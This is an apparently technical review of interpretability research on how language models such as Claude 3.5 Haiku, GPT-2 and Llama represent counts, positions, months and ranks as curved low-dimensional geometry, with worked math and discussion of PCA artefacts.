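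Gurnee and colleagues report that Haiku's curve also allows a linear map of this kind, and that attention heads use it to compare the character count with the line width. The loops from the particle simulation also ripple, but they generally don't allow such a map. Ringing alone is therefore no evidence that a model can shift a count by rotation. An exact shift needs a matching sine and cosine at each frequency, which tight packing doesn't guarantee.

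### Where the similarity comes from

All of this assumes that neighbouring values should have similar vectors. Two theories try to explain why they do.

Modell and colleagues begin with the concept itself, which they define as a set of values with a distance $d$ between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that for nearby values, cosine similarity is a decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $g(d^2)$ have a squared distance of $2-2g(d^2)$, which for small $d$ is approximately $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. Each small step in the variable therefore covers a proportional length of the curve, and adding up the steps gives their main theorem:

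$$\text{length along the curve} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\ \times\ \text{length in the variable}.$$

Equal changes in the variable cover equal lengths of the curve, however much it bends. On the five-dimensional loop above, two points whose variable differs by a small angle $\theta$ have a cosine similarity of about $1-\theta^2$, compared with about $1-\theta^2/2$ on a plain circle. The loop is therefore $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ times as long as a plain circle of the same radius.

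Modell and colleagues tested the prediction on dates, using vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model. Distance along the curve between two dates correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year. In GPT-2 small, twentieth-century years appeared along the curve in almost perfect order, but recent years took up more of its length than earlier ones. When the researchers instead measured time on the scale $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. The evidence for colours was weaker.

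The logarithmic scale is plausible, since web text probably discusses recent years in more detail than earlier ones. But Modell and colleagues introduced it only after the ordinary scale had failed. Any smooth curve fits some measure of distance, because one can always define distance as length along the curve. The theory is therefore testable only if researchers choose the distance in advance. Its assumptions also concern only nearby values, so it is compatible with ringing but doesn't predict it.

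Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, look for the source of the similarity in the training text. Their proofs concern word embeddings, which are vectors learned only from how often words occur near each other. In such a model, the inner product of the vectors for words $i$ and $j$ is approximately

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

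where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. Suppose that for two months this number depends only on the time between them, so that January is to March as May is to July. The matrix of similarities then has the same shifted rows as in the toy model, and the months must lie on a Fourier loop. The mathematics is the same as before, but here the statistics of language determine $f$.

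In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the similarity of two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. If $\sigma$ is the range over which it falls, on a scale where the year has length 2, the variance of the $m$-th wave is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2m^2}.$$

The slowest wave has the most variance, so the months look like a circle in a plot of the first two components. The second wave has at least a quarter as much variance as the first, so further components should show ripples. Modell and colleagues saw something like this in the language model Mistral 7B, where weekdays and months form circles when viewed from above but weave up and down in a third component. For a variable with two ends, such as historical years, Karkada and colleagues derive an open curve made of similar waves.

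They also deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The explanation is that the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December", and "beach" near "August". The deletion changes only 144 entries of a matrix with 25,000 rows, so it barely affects the main eigenvectors. They could recover the order of the months from a handful of strongly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen". This is good evidence that the circle of months comes from the text and not from the method of analysis.

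Language models show the same shapes, but the proofs don't cover them. Context also matters in these models: when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer. The theory applies even less to the character count, because no word means "42 characters into the line", so there are no co-occurrences for a model to learn from. The similarity of neighbouring counts must have another source, possibly the model's uncertainty. If its estimate is typically off by about five characters, the estimate often can't distinguish 42 from 45, and giving the two similar vectors would reduce the model's accuracy only slightly.

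### Would any smooth data look the same?

One objection is that PCA finds sinusoids in almost any smoothly varying data. The helix and its ripples might then show only that nearby counts have similar representations, and nothing about how the model works.

Statisticians have long known a version of this effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, applied multidimensional scaling to 669 votes by 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives. This method represents each member as a point and places the points so that the distances between them match the differences between members' voting records as closely as possible. The points formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

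Diaconis and colleagues explain the shape with a simple model. Members stand on a straight line from left to right, and each bill divides the line at a random point, with everyone on one side voting yes and everyone on the other voting no. Moving along the line changes one vote after another, and none changes back. In a space with one axis per bill, the path therefore makes a right-angle turn at every change, although the political spectrum is straight. For positions $x$ from 0 to 1, the two largest components are approximately $\sin(3.67(x-\tfrac12))$ and $\cos(6.39(x-\tfrac12))$ plus a constant, and plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. The order of members along the horseshoe mostly agreed with independent ratings of how liberal each member was.

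In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) used the term "phantom oscillations" for waves that PCA finds in data that doesn't oscillate. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, take Shinn's result as a warning that the most intuitive reading of PCA plots can mislead. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations can come from noise, smoothness over time or space, or small misalignments between recordings. Typically, each principal component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance.

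*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example of misalignment. In it, all neurons respond with the same bump of activity, but researchers record them in separate sessions, so the bumps are slightly shifted in time relative to each other. PCA then finds several wave-like components even though there is only one signal. This cause doesn't apply to a transformer, because researchers read all coordinates of an activation at the same token. Smoothness, however, is a serious alternative explanation.

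In the voting model, the points form a path of many equal steps, each at a right angle to all the others. The $m$-th component of this path explains a share of $6/(\pi^2m^2)$ of the variance. The first six components explain 91%, compared with 95% for Haiku's character count. This path needs twelve components to reach 95%, but a smoother random path would need fewer. A curve with no structure beyond the order of its points can therefore look about as compact as Haiku's.

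Wave-shaped components, a low embedding dimension and a close Fourier fit are therefore poor evidence that training has found an especially efficient design. Similar-looking helices in two models also don't show that the models share a mechanism, since smoothness alone could produce both.

PCA only projects the data and can't bend a straight line, so Haiku's counts do lie on a curve, and their order along it is real. The ringing is harder to dismiss than the waves. In the voting model, once PCA has subtracted the mean, the inner product of two members' vectors falls steadily with the distance between them and never rises back above zero. In Haiku the similarity does rise back above zero, and PCA can't be the cause, because the ringing appears in direct comparisons of the vectors. This suggests that the faster waves in Haiku stay strong up to some cutoff, whereas in the voting model they fade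 gradually. The cutoff could still have a mundane cause, such as the small number of attention heads that compute the count.

Smoothness also doesn't explain waves with a special period. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that several language models represent numbers on a helix, and other researchers have found circles for individual decimal digits. On a circle for the units digit, 9 lies next to 0, and the numbers from 0 to 99 go around ten times. Smoothness favours the slowest waves, so it doesn't explain one that repeats every ten numbers. *From Neurons to Neutrons* makes a similar argument about a network trained on nuclear physics, whose vectors for proton numbers separate even from odd.

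Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, intervened on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving an activation along the circle of weekdays took the predicted answer through the days in order, while moving it in a straight line across the circle made the prediction jump between days that are not adjacent. Later layers therefore respond to the position on the circle, which no PCA plot could establish. The result doesn't show that the curvature serves a purpose, because a straight line would leave the region of normal activations whatever gave the curve its shape.

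Researchers need to compare a specific shape with a generic smooth curve to show that the data are not merely smooth. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) did this for two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They accepted a circle, helix or other named shape only if the data favoured it over a cubic polynomial by a factor of at least about 150. In all 338 cases where the evidence clearly singled out one shape, that shape was a torus or a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value). They also checked whether a shape belonged to the quantity in question or to a related one, such as the units digit of a number being added. By their criterion, 81% of the shapes they checked came from related quantities.

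A cubic polynomial can reproduce a horseshoe but not a smooth curve with many bends, so the character count needs a stricter control. Researchers could generate random smooth curves whose neighbouring points are as similar as Haiku's, analyse them in the same way and see how often their similarities return above zero. They could also fit a linear map that slides part of the curve forward by five characters within its six dimensions, then test it on counts left out of the fit. The second test would probably be more revealing, because an exact slide needs pairs of sines and cosines with the same frequency, and a smooth curve with two ends tends to have a different frequency in each component, as in the voting model.

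## How attention heads compute with the curves

To predict a line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to count the characters on the current line, compare the count with the line width and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space. Gurnee and colleagues traced these steps to particular attention heads and subspaces of the residual stream. Almost every step consists of weighted sums and fixed linear maps, so the result depends heavily on how the curves lie relative to one another.

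### Counting the characters

The count starts from the token embeddings, which encode each token's length but not its place in the line. Attention heads therefore have to gather the lengths of all tokens since the last newline.

In principle a single head could do this. In a toy design by Gurnee and colleagues, the head puts all its attention on the last newline when a line begins and then moves a fixed share $\alpha$ to each new token. The newline adds nothing to the head's output. Each token adds a vector in a fixed direction $u$, with a length proportional to its number of characters $c_t$. After $j$ tokens the output is

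$$\sum_{t=1}^{j}\alpha\, c_t\, u = \alpha\,(c_1+\dots+c_j)\,u ,$$

which is exactly proportional to the character count. If $\alpha$ is 1/40, the design works for 40 tokens, after which the newline has no attention left to give up. Softmax also makes a fixed share hard to achieve. If every token receives $r$ times as much weight as the newline, its share is $r/(1+rj)$, which shrinks as the line grows. And even a perfect version would put the counts on a straight line, where neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart.

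The counting heads in layer 0, Haiku's first layer, also use the newline as a resting place, but each covers only part of the line. A head attends to the newline for the first $s$ tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of $r$. The attention that remains on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has. The head's OV circuit converts this into characters, using an average token length of about four:

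- With all attention on the newline, the output points to a count of about $4s$.
- With none on the newline, it points to about $4(s+r)$.
- In between, it is a blend of the two.

The OV circuit then adjusts the estimate if the tokens in the window are longer or shorter than average.

For the head L0H1 (head 1 of layer 0), $s$ is about 4 and $r$ is between 4 and 8. The rule gives 16 characters while the head attends to the newline, and the head's output does favour counts from 5 to 20 and suppress those from 30 to 80. After its attention leaves the newline, the rule gives between 32 and 48, a range that includes the head's default of about 40. Tokens of fewer than four characters shift the output towards counts of 10 to 35, and tokens of five or more shift it the other way.

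If every word, the number and the comma are single tokens, the last line of the aluminum prompt has eight tokens averaging 5.25 characters. L0H1 would start from its default of 40 and adjust upwards, and the true count is 42. But it would give a similar answer on a line twice as long, because its window would then contain only the latest tokens. A line of 150 characters has about 33 tokens, so the model needs other heads that keep attending to the newline for longer. Gurnee and colleagues found that the layer 0 heads differ in how long they attend to it. Most of them also attend more strongly to longer tokens.

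### How straight pieces make a curve

Each of these heads adds outputs to the residual stream that lie almost on a straight line. Each output is a weighted average of what the head copies from the newline and what it copies from ordinary tokens, so it moves along the segment between the two as attention shifts. The adjustment for token length moves it only slightly off that segment.

The sum of several such outputs can still bend, because the heads move at different counts. If $a_h(c)$ is how far head $h$ has moved along its direction $u_h$ at count $c$, the sum and its direction of travel are

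$$p(c)=\sum_h a_h(c)\,u_h, \qquad p'(c)=\sum_h a_h'(c)\,u_h .$$

At each count, the curve moves in the direction of the heads whose outputs are changing. For example, three heads might have output directions that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If their outputs change one after another, each by the same distance, their sum traces a triangle. If the ranges of counts over which they change overlap, the triangle's corners are rounded.

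This also limits the dimension of the curve, because five perfectly straight outputs can span at most five dimensions, however many counts they represent. The count curve at layer 2 spans about six dimensions, after further heads have contributed. Its low dimension may therefore result as much from the small number of counting heads as from any optimal packing of the counts.

Five layer 0 heads together predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Assuming each line width contributes the same amount of text, the typical error is about 9 characters with the five heads and about 6 with the eleven. The layer 1 heads repeat the layer 0 procedure, but they can also use the rough count that layer 0 has written at each token. These inputs lie on a curve, so the output of even a single layer 1 head is curved.

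### Comparing the count with the line width

The newline at the end of each line stores that line's length. Haiku computes this length with a similar procedure but some different heads. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the heads differ because the usual attention sink doesn't work when the current token is itself a newline.

Attention heads called boundary heads can then attend from later tokens to the newline and compare the line width stored there with the current character count. To study these heads, Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers for the line width like those for the character count and compared the two sets of weight vectors. In the residual stream, the vector for a count is most similar to the vector for the same width, but their cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.25 (an angle of about 75 degrees), so the two curves lie in largely separate subspaces.

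After the vectors pass through a boundary head's query and key weights, their maximum similarity rises to about 1 and occurs where the count is slightly smaller than the width. The weights rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset, so the head attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

A two-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose the model represents a count $i$ and a width $k$ as points on a circle, with $\omega$ degrees per character:

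$$a_i=(\cos\omega i,\ \sin\omega i), \qquad b_k=(\cos\omega k,\ \sin\omega k).$$

If the head first rotates $a_i$ by $\omega\varepsilon$, the dot product of the two vectors is

$$\cos\big(\omega(i+\varepsilon-k)\big).$$

This depends only on the number of characters remaining, $k-i$, and is highest when that number equals $\varepsilon$. The table uses 2 degrees per character and an offset of 5 characters, and compares the result with the plain product of the two numbers.

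| Count | Width | Remaining | Product | Dot product after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 0.995 |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 6,000 | 0.34 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | 9,200 | 0.995 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 9,500 | 1 |

The rotated dot product peaks when 5 characters remain, whatever the width. The plain product can't peak there because, at a fixed width, it is linear in the count.

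The head can also compare the two numbers without a circle. If a constant accompanies each number, the head can take the dot product of $(i, 1)$ and $(1, -k)$, which is $i-k$. This rises steadily as the line fills up and reaches zero at the boundary, whatever the line width. The comparison therefore requires a second dimension but not a curve. The better argument for the curve is that it keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart.

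*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses the same kind of rotation in a theoretical account of attention to token positions. Its rotation moves every position back by one, so applying it $j$ times lets a head find the token exactly $j$ places back.

Haiku's count curve has more than two dimensions, which makes the match more precise. On a loop of 150 counts, the similarity falls to zero after 37.5 characters for a plain circle and after 30 for the five-dimensional loop from the Fourier model. The extra dimensions also cause ringing, so the scores rise slightly again for counts far from the width. Softmax makes this mostly harmless. For example, if the peak has a similarity of 1, a distant ripple has 0.2 and the head multiplies similarities by 10, the ripple gets about 1/3,000 of the peak's weight.

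The similarity of about 1 depends on the coordinates inside the head, so it needs some caution. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this point about studies that compare the keys within a head. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing the query weights $W_Q$ with $GW_Q$ and the key weights $W_K$ with $G^{-\top}W_K$ keeps every attention score the same but can change the angles between queries and keys. For example, suppose a query and a key both equal $(1,1)$. Doubling the query's first coordinate and halving its second gives $(2,\tfrac12)$, and the key becomes $(\tfrac12,2)$. Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.47. The exact value in Haiku is therefore weaker evidence than the shifted peak and the contrast with the random head. Raw attention scores would be better evidence still.

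### Why one boundary head is not enough

A single boundary head can produce the same output for two different numbers of remaining characters, because its attention to the newline rises as the line fills up and then falls again. Gurnee and colleagues describe a head in Haiku that responds almost identically to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

In the two-dimensional example, a head with an offset of 11 characters would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, since both are equally far from 11 and give a dot product of 0.98. A second head with an offset of 5 would distinguish them, because its dot product is 1 for 5 remaining characters and 0.91 for 17.

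Haiku uses sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets, and such sets occur in several layers. In the set that Gurnee and colleagues describe in most detail, the heads' outputs change most over these ranges:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
| Head 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, as one would expect if the head copies nearly the same vector from the newline each time and only the amount of attention varies. The three outputs sum to a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced points. Counting and comparing therefore both work by adding several nearly straight outputs to form a curve that no single head could produce.

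Some heads rotate the count towards smaller widths instead of larger ones. This can be useful because a newline stores only the length of its own line, which may be shorter than the limit. The finished lines in the aluminum prompt have 49 and 47 characters, so the current line can pass 47 and still be within the limit.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words and identified three heads in layer 18 that respond at different but overlapping distances from the end of the sentence. They then gave it text with several random strings of equal length. The heads' keys encode the length of an earlier string, their queries encode the position in the current one, and both lie on curves. In two of the heads, each position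 most closely matches the length equal to it, while in the third it tends to match longer lengths. All three heads share the same keys, so the difference in offset must come from their query weights. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, found that the rotation for indentation is 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in Gemma models.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

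The boundary heads supply the number of characters remaining, but the right prediction also depends on the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues examined this step with an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt strengthen or weaken each other and the output. The most influential feature for the aluminum prompt is active when the next word would overrun the line. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature for the planned word "aluminum" and a feature that detects the approaching boundary. The boundary feature appears about a third of the way through the model and doesn't depend on the length of the next word. Other late features suppress the newline when the next word just fits.

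To find the geometry behind this, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the model, once for each number of remaining characters and once for each length of the next token. For values from 1 to 15, the two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and bend only moderately. As a simplification, suppose they are straight. If $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors at a right angle, $i$ is the number of characters remaining and $j$ is the length of the next word, the combined representation is

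$$p_{ij}=i\,u+j\,v, \qquad (v-u)\cdot p_{ij}=j-i .$$

The model should break the line when $j-i$ is positive, so a single flat boundary separates the two cases. For "aluminum" with its space and full stop, $j-i$ is $10-8=2$, so the model should output a newline. For "tin" with its space, $j-i$ is $4-8=-4$, so the word fits.

If word length and the number of characters left on the line lay along the same direction, their sum would be 18 for a ten-character word with eight characters left and for an eight-character word with ten left, although only the first word overruns the line. Any two different directions avoid this problem, but a right angle also lets later layers read either quantity without interference from the other.

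On real text, the boundary derived from these averages separates line breaks from other positions with an AUC of 0.91. A random line break therefore scores higher than a random position without one 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors come from reducing the representation to three dimensions. Others come from the labels, which use the word that follows in the text, while the model has to predict that word.

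A more thorough method would consider every possible next word and give the newline the probability of all those that don't fit. The words that do fit would keep the probabilities they have in the same text without line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues compared predictions with and without line breaks and found them quite different, so Haiku doesn't seem to work this way. A few late features do implement part of this idea by lowering the probability of long tokens in general. If the model is wrong about the next word, the actual word must at least be short enough to fit.

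### What the account leaves out

The largest gap in this explanation is how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it might use the longest line or a moving average of recent ones. In the aluminum prompt, the longest finished line has 49 characters and the plain average is 48. The maximum is the better choice because no line can be longer than the limit. The model might also never compute a single width, since a boundary head can compare the count with each earlier newline separately and softmax then blends the results.

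Results from another model suggest that this gap matters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) measured how far Llama-3.1-8B's line breaks are from the correct position. The average error was 13.5 characters, but 32.9 when only one to three lines came before. The number of characters on the current line doesn't depend on how many lines precede it, so most of the extra error probably comes from inferring the line width, or from recognising that the text has a fixed width at all.

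Fine-tuning on the task reduced the average error to 4.6 characters. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved three-dimensional count representation from the fine-tuned model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore come from changes outside these three dimensions, and a cleaner count curve isn't enough to make the model good at the task.

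The geometric account of the decision also doesn't fully explain how the model handles words of several tokens. It uses the length of the next token, but a long word may begin with a short token that would fit on the line by itself. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model must have another mechanism for such words.

They also did not study how Haiku handles uncertainty in its count. If Haiku's final estimate were only as precise as their classifier is after layer 1, and its errors were normally distributed, the chance that "aluminum" doesn't fit would be only about 66%. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 79%. Later layers may have a more precise count, or Haiku may be somewhat overconfident.

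Finally, the account of counting ignores the MLP layers, because attention heads affect the count representation four times as much. This simplification is reasonable, but it leaves out about a fifth of the combined effect. Unlike a sum of head outputs, an MLP can bend a straight input directly, so the MLPs may contribute more to the curve's shape than to its overall size.

### Features and geometry as two descriptions

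The same computation can be described with sparse features instead of curves. Suppose the current token's activation is a sum of count features with strengths $f_a$ and directions $d_a$, and the newline's activation is a sum of width features with strengths $g_b$ and directions $e_b$. A boundary head's attention score is then

$$\sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\;\big(d_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_b\big).$$

The number in brackets measures how strongly a count feature draws the head's attention to a width feature. The calculation is the same as before, apart from errors in reconstructing the activations. In Haiku, the strongest pair on one prompt was a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 and a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

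With ten features for the count and ten for the width, each boundary head has 100 such numbers. The geometric description replaces them with one fact, that the head aligns each count with a width a few characters larger. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail of the feature description a "complexity tax". The geometric description also let them predict, after finding one boundary head, that there were others. They reasoned that the head's nearly straight output could not produce a curve alone, and they then found the other heads.

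However, Gurnee and colleagues could not have started with the geometry, because they learned from the features which quantities to look for and where. They relied on features alone for the choice of "aluminum" as the next word, because that part of the computation has no numerical variable along which to draw a curve.

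## Token position, order of mention and rank

GPT-2 receives each token's position as a learned vector, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compute its character counts. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so it has 1,024 position vectors, and researchers can examine the shape they form without running the model.

### The GPT-2 helix

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to the position vectors. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, three principal components explain about 90% of the variance, and the positions form a helix in those three dimensions. Yedidia looked at nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and found a clear helix in all but GPT-2 XL. The first and last positions are outliers, and in OpenAI's models the first hundred or so positions are further apart than the rest and lie partly in other dimensions.

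The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. In the voting model discussed earlier, three components already hold 83%. The helix itself is better evidence of structure, because generic smooth paths tend to lack its matching sine and cosine:

$$p(t) = (r\cos\omega t,\ r\sin\omega t,\ ct).$$

Going back $N$ tokens rotates the first two coordinates by a fixed angle and lowers the third by a fixed amount, whatever the position $t$. An attention head could use this to find the token $N$ places back. Readers of Yedidia's post proposed this as the reason for the helix, but one of them pointed out that the same method would work equally well on a straight line.

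A helix can space positions further apart than a straight line can. If every position vector must lie within a distance $R$ of the origin, a line can be at most $2R$ long. A helix with three turns, a radius of $0.9R$ and a height of $0.87R$ also fits, and it is $17R$ long, so neighbouring positions are 8.5 times as far apart. Its vectors also have nearly equal lengths, between $0.9R$ and $R$. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, and suggested that this limits the side effects of normalisation. Normalisation rescales the sum of the token and position vectors, so a longer position vector would reduce the token vector's contribution.

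GPT-2 probably doesn't use the helix to look back. GPT-2 small has heads that attend to the previous token, but a test that averages the position vectors in groups of five or ten suggests that these heads don't find it by looking up the exact position and the one before it. Not all models with learned position vectors have a periodic structure. In the 350-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT, the similarity of two position vectors oscillates with the distance between them (a case of ringing), as it does in GPT-2, but the smaller and larger versions lack this pattern.

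### Position in deeper layers and in rotary models

The position vectors show only what enters the first layer. Deeper in the network, researchers can separate position from content by extending the averaging used for character counts. If $h_{c,t}$ is the activation at position $t$ of text $c$, they write

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over all texts at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in text $c$ minus $\mu$. The remainder holds everything that depends on position and text together. In GPT-2, the position part stays a smooth, low-dimensional and often spiral curve from layer to layer, nearly orthogonal to the context part. The method misses a lot, however, because features such as a character count depend on both text and position and so end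 up mostly in the remainder.

This decomposition doesn't need a position vector, so it also applies to current models with rotary encoding. If $R_t$ is the rotation that such a model applies at position $t$, the attention score is

$$(R_i q)^\top (R_j k) = q^\top R_{j-i}\, k,$$

which depends on the two positions only through the distance $j-i$. Designers have thus built in the rotation that GPT-2 would have had to learn, and the residual stream no longer needs a position curve for this purpose.

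*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that an image model with added position vectors stores position in about 20 sparse features that respond to particular rows or columns. Zeroing these features removes the spatial structure from every later layer, and moving them between patches lowers classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. The rotary models have no comparable features. They recompute position inside attention at every layer, so later layers can rebuild much of what an intervention destroys in early ones.

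In language models, unlike these image models, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, which reveals position even without a position encoding. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $t$ tokens, the first token gets a share of $1/t$, so the amount of the first token's vector in the output indicates $t$. Positions then lie along a straight line, and the gaps between them shrink quickly, from 0.5 between positions 1 and 2 to about 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101.

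Rotary language models may carry some position information in the residual stream. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, report geometric patterns along the sequence in LLaMA-7B, where the first token's vector is also much longer than the others. But LLaMA-7B is an older model, and the patterns could be a by-product of causal attention, unused by later layers.

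### Order of mention

A model can number other things besides tokens, such as the facts in a text. Given "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and the question "What does Bob eat?", a model could look for the fact about Bob or for the second fact. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) presents evidence that language models look for the second fact, using the name in the question to work out which position to read from.

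The experiments use the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after the question. The hypothesis is that in certain layers this state is approximately

$$h(C,q) = c_C + a_p,$$

where $c_C$ depends on the list of facts $C$, and $a_p$ is an address for the fact in place $p$, the same for every list. Changing the question from fact 1 to fact 2 should therefore always add $a_2-a_1$, whoever the facts are about. If the two facts trade places, the same change of question should add the opposite vector. If models stored the name instead, the order of the facts would make no difference.

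Zhou tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. With new names, the change had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.93 with the change measured on other lists. With the facts reversed, the similarity was −0.82 to −0.93. The addresses follow the order of the facts, not the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. For questions of this kind, the state was closer to the address for the fact's place than to the one for the person's place in at least 96% of cases.

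Zhou tested whether the addresses affect answers by averaging the changes over one set of four-fact lists and adding the result to the state for a question about a new list. If the new list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", adding the average change from place 1 to place 2 should change the answer about Petra from "buckwheat" to "amaranth".

| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
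|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between questions explained by order of mention | 66% | 29% | 49% |
| Intended answer after adding the vector, lists | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| Intended answer after adding the vector, paragraphs | 45% | 42% | 14% |
| Intended answer after inserting the list's own state for the other question | 97% | 96% | 92% |

Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. When filler text broke the link between a fact's place in the list and its distance in tokens, the answers followed the place far more often than the distance. Copying a whole state from a question about another list also worked. The model then usually answered from its own list, at the place the other question had asked about, so the state specifies a place in the list rather than the fact at that place.

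The evidence is strong for Qwen but weaker for Llama, whose answers changed as intended in only about a third of cases. The addresses also work in only a few layers, which in Qwen lie between about two thirds and four fifths of the way through the model. In Gemma, success falls from 44% to zero between one layer and the next. After that, the state increasingly contains the answer itself.

Earlier work, which Zhou reviews, found order in the tokens of the facts, within one text. Feng and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that models bind related entities, such as a person and the food they eat, by tagging them with identifiers. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui changed such bindings by editing a low-rank subspace of the entities' activations, and Prakash and others found that models look up information by an identifier for its order. Zhou adds that the question's state carries a matching address that works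 across texts. Gur-Arieh and others found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, where models rely more on other mechanisms, such as matching words.

The geometry of the addresses may explain the weak middle. In lists of eight facts, the distance between consecutive addresses shrinks along the list, and the last distance is 0.44 times the first in Qwen, 0.25 times in Llama and 0.13 times in Gemma. An address far from its neighbours is easier to reach by adding a vector, and the first fact's address, which is the most isolated, is the easiest to reach. The distances depend on a fact's position counted from the start of the list, and cutting off later facts barely changes them.

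Zhou's description of the addresses as low-rank needs qualification. The four addresses of a four-fact list form a tetrahedron in three dimensions, but any four points fit in three dimensions, so the informative result is that different lists share the same three. With eight facts, the addresses could span seven dimensions. Their first two principal components hold 58% of the variance in Qwen, 84% in Gemma and 77% in Llama, compared with 79% for a path of seven equal steps, all at right angles to one another. The addresses are therefore about as compact as such a path in Gemma and Llama, and less compact in Qwen. They do not lie on a straight line in any of the three models.

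Models seem to learn this scheme early. After OLMo-2-7B had trained on 5 billion tokens, reversing the facts barely altered the change between questions (a similarity of 0.98), as if the model represented the question by name. By 42 billion tokens, the similarity was −0.61, although the model still answered only half of the questions correctly.

### Rank learned from comparisons

In the cases so far, the text or the designers supply the order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) tests whether a model can discover an order that none of its inputs gives. Singh trained one-layer transformers on 10, 15 or 20 arbitrary items with a hidden ranking, showing them only which of two adjacent items ranks higher. With 15 items, a model trains on 28 comparisons, counting both directions, and is tested on the other 182.

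The models learned the training comparisons almost immediately and the distant ones only later. As they learned the distant ones, the item embeddings became ordered by rank along their first principal component. For 15 items, position along this component correlated at 0.96 with rank. The models were also more confident about items further apart in rank, as people and animals are in similar experiments. All these measurements come from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test pairs, so they show the arrangement at its best. With further training, both the arrangement and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated.

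Singh explains the line by weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Suppose the model compares items by their scores $s_i = w^\top h_i$ along a fixed unit vector $w$, and each adjacent pair must differ by at least $\gamma$. The penalty then favours the solution to

$$\min \sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}-s_i\ge\gamma .$$

Any part of an embedding at a right angle to $w$ adds to its length without helping the comparison, so the best solution has none, and the items lie on a straight line. They are equally spaced because any wider gap would lengthen the embeddings for no benefit. Consistent with this, models trained without weight decay never formed the line.

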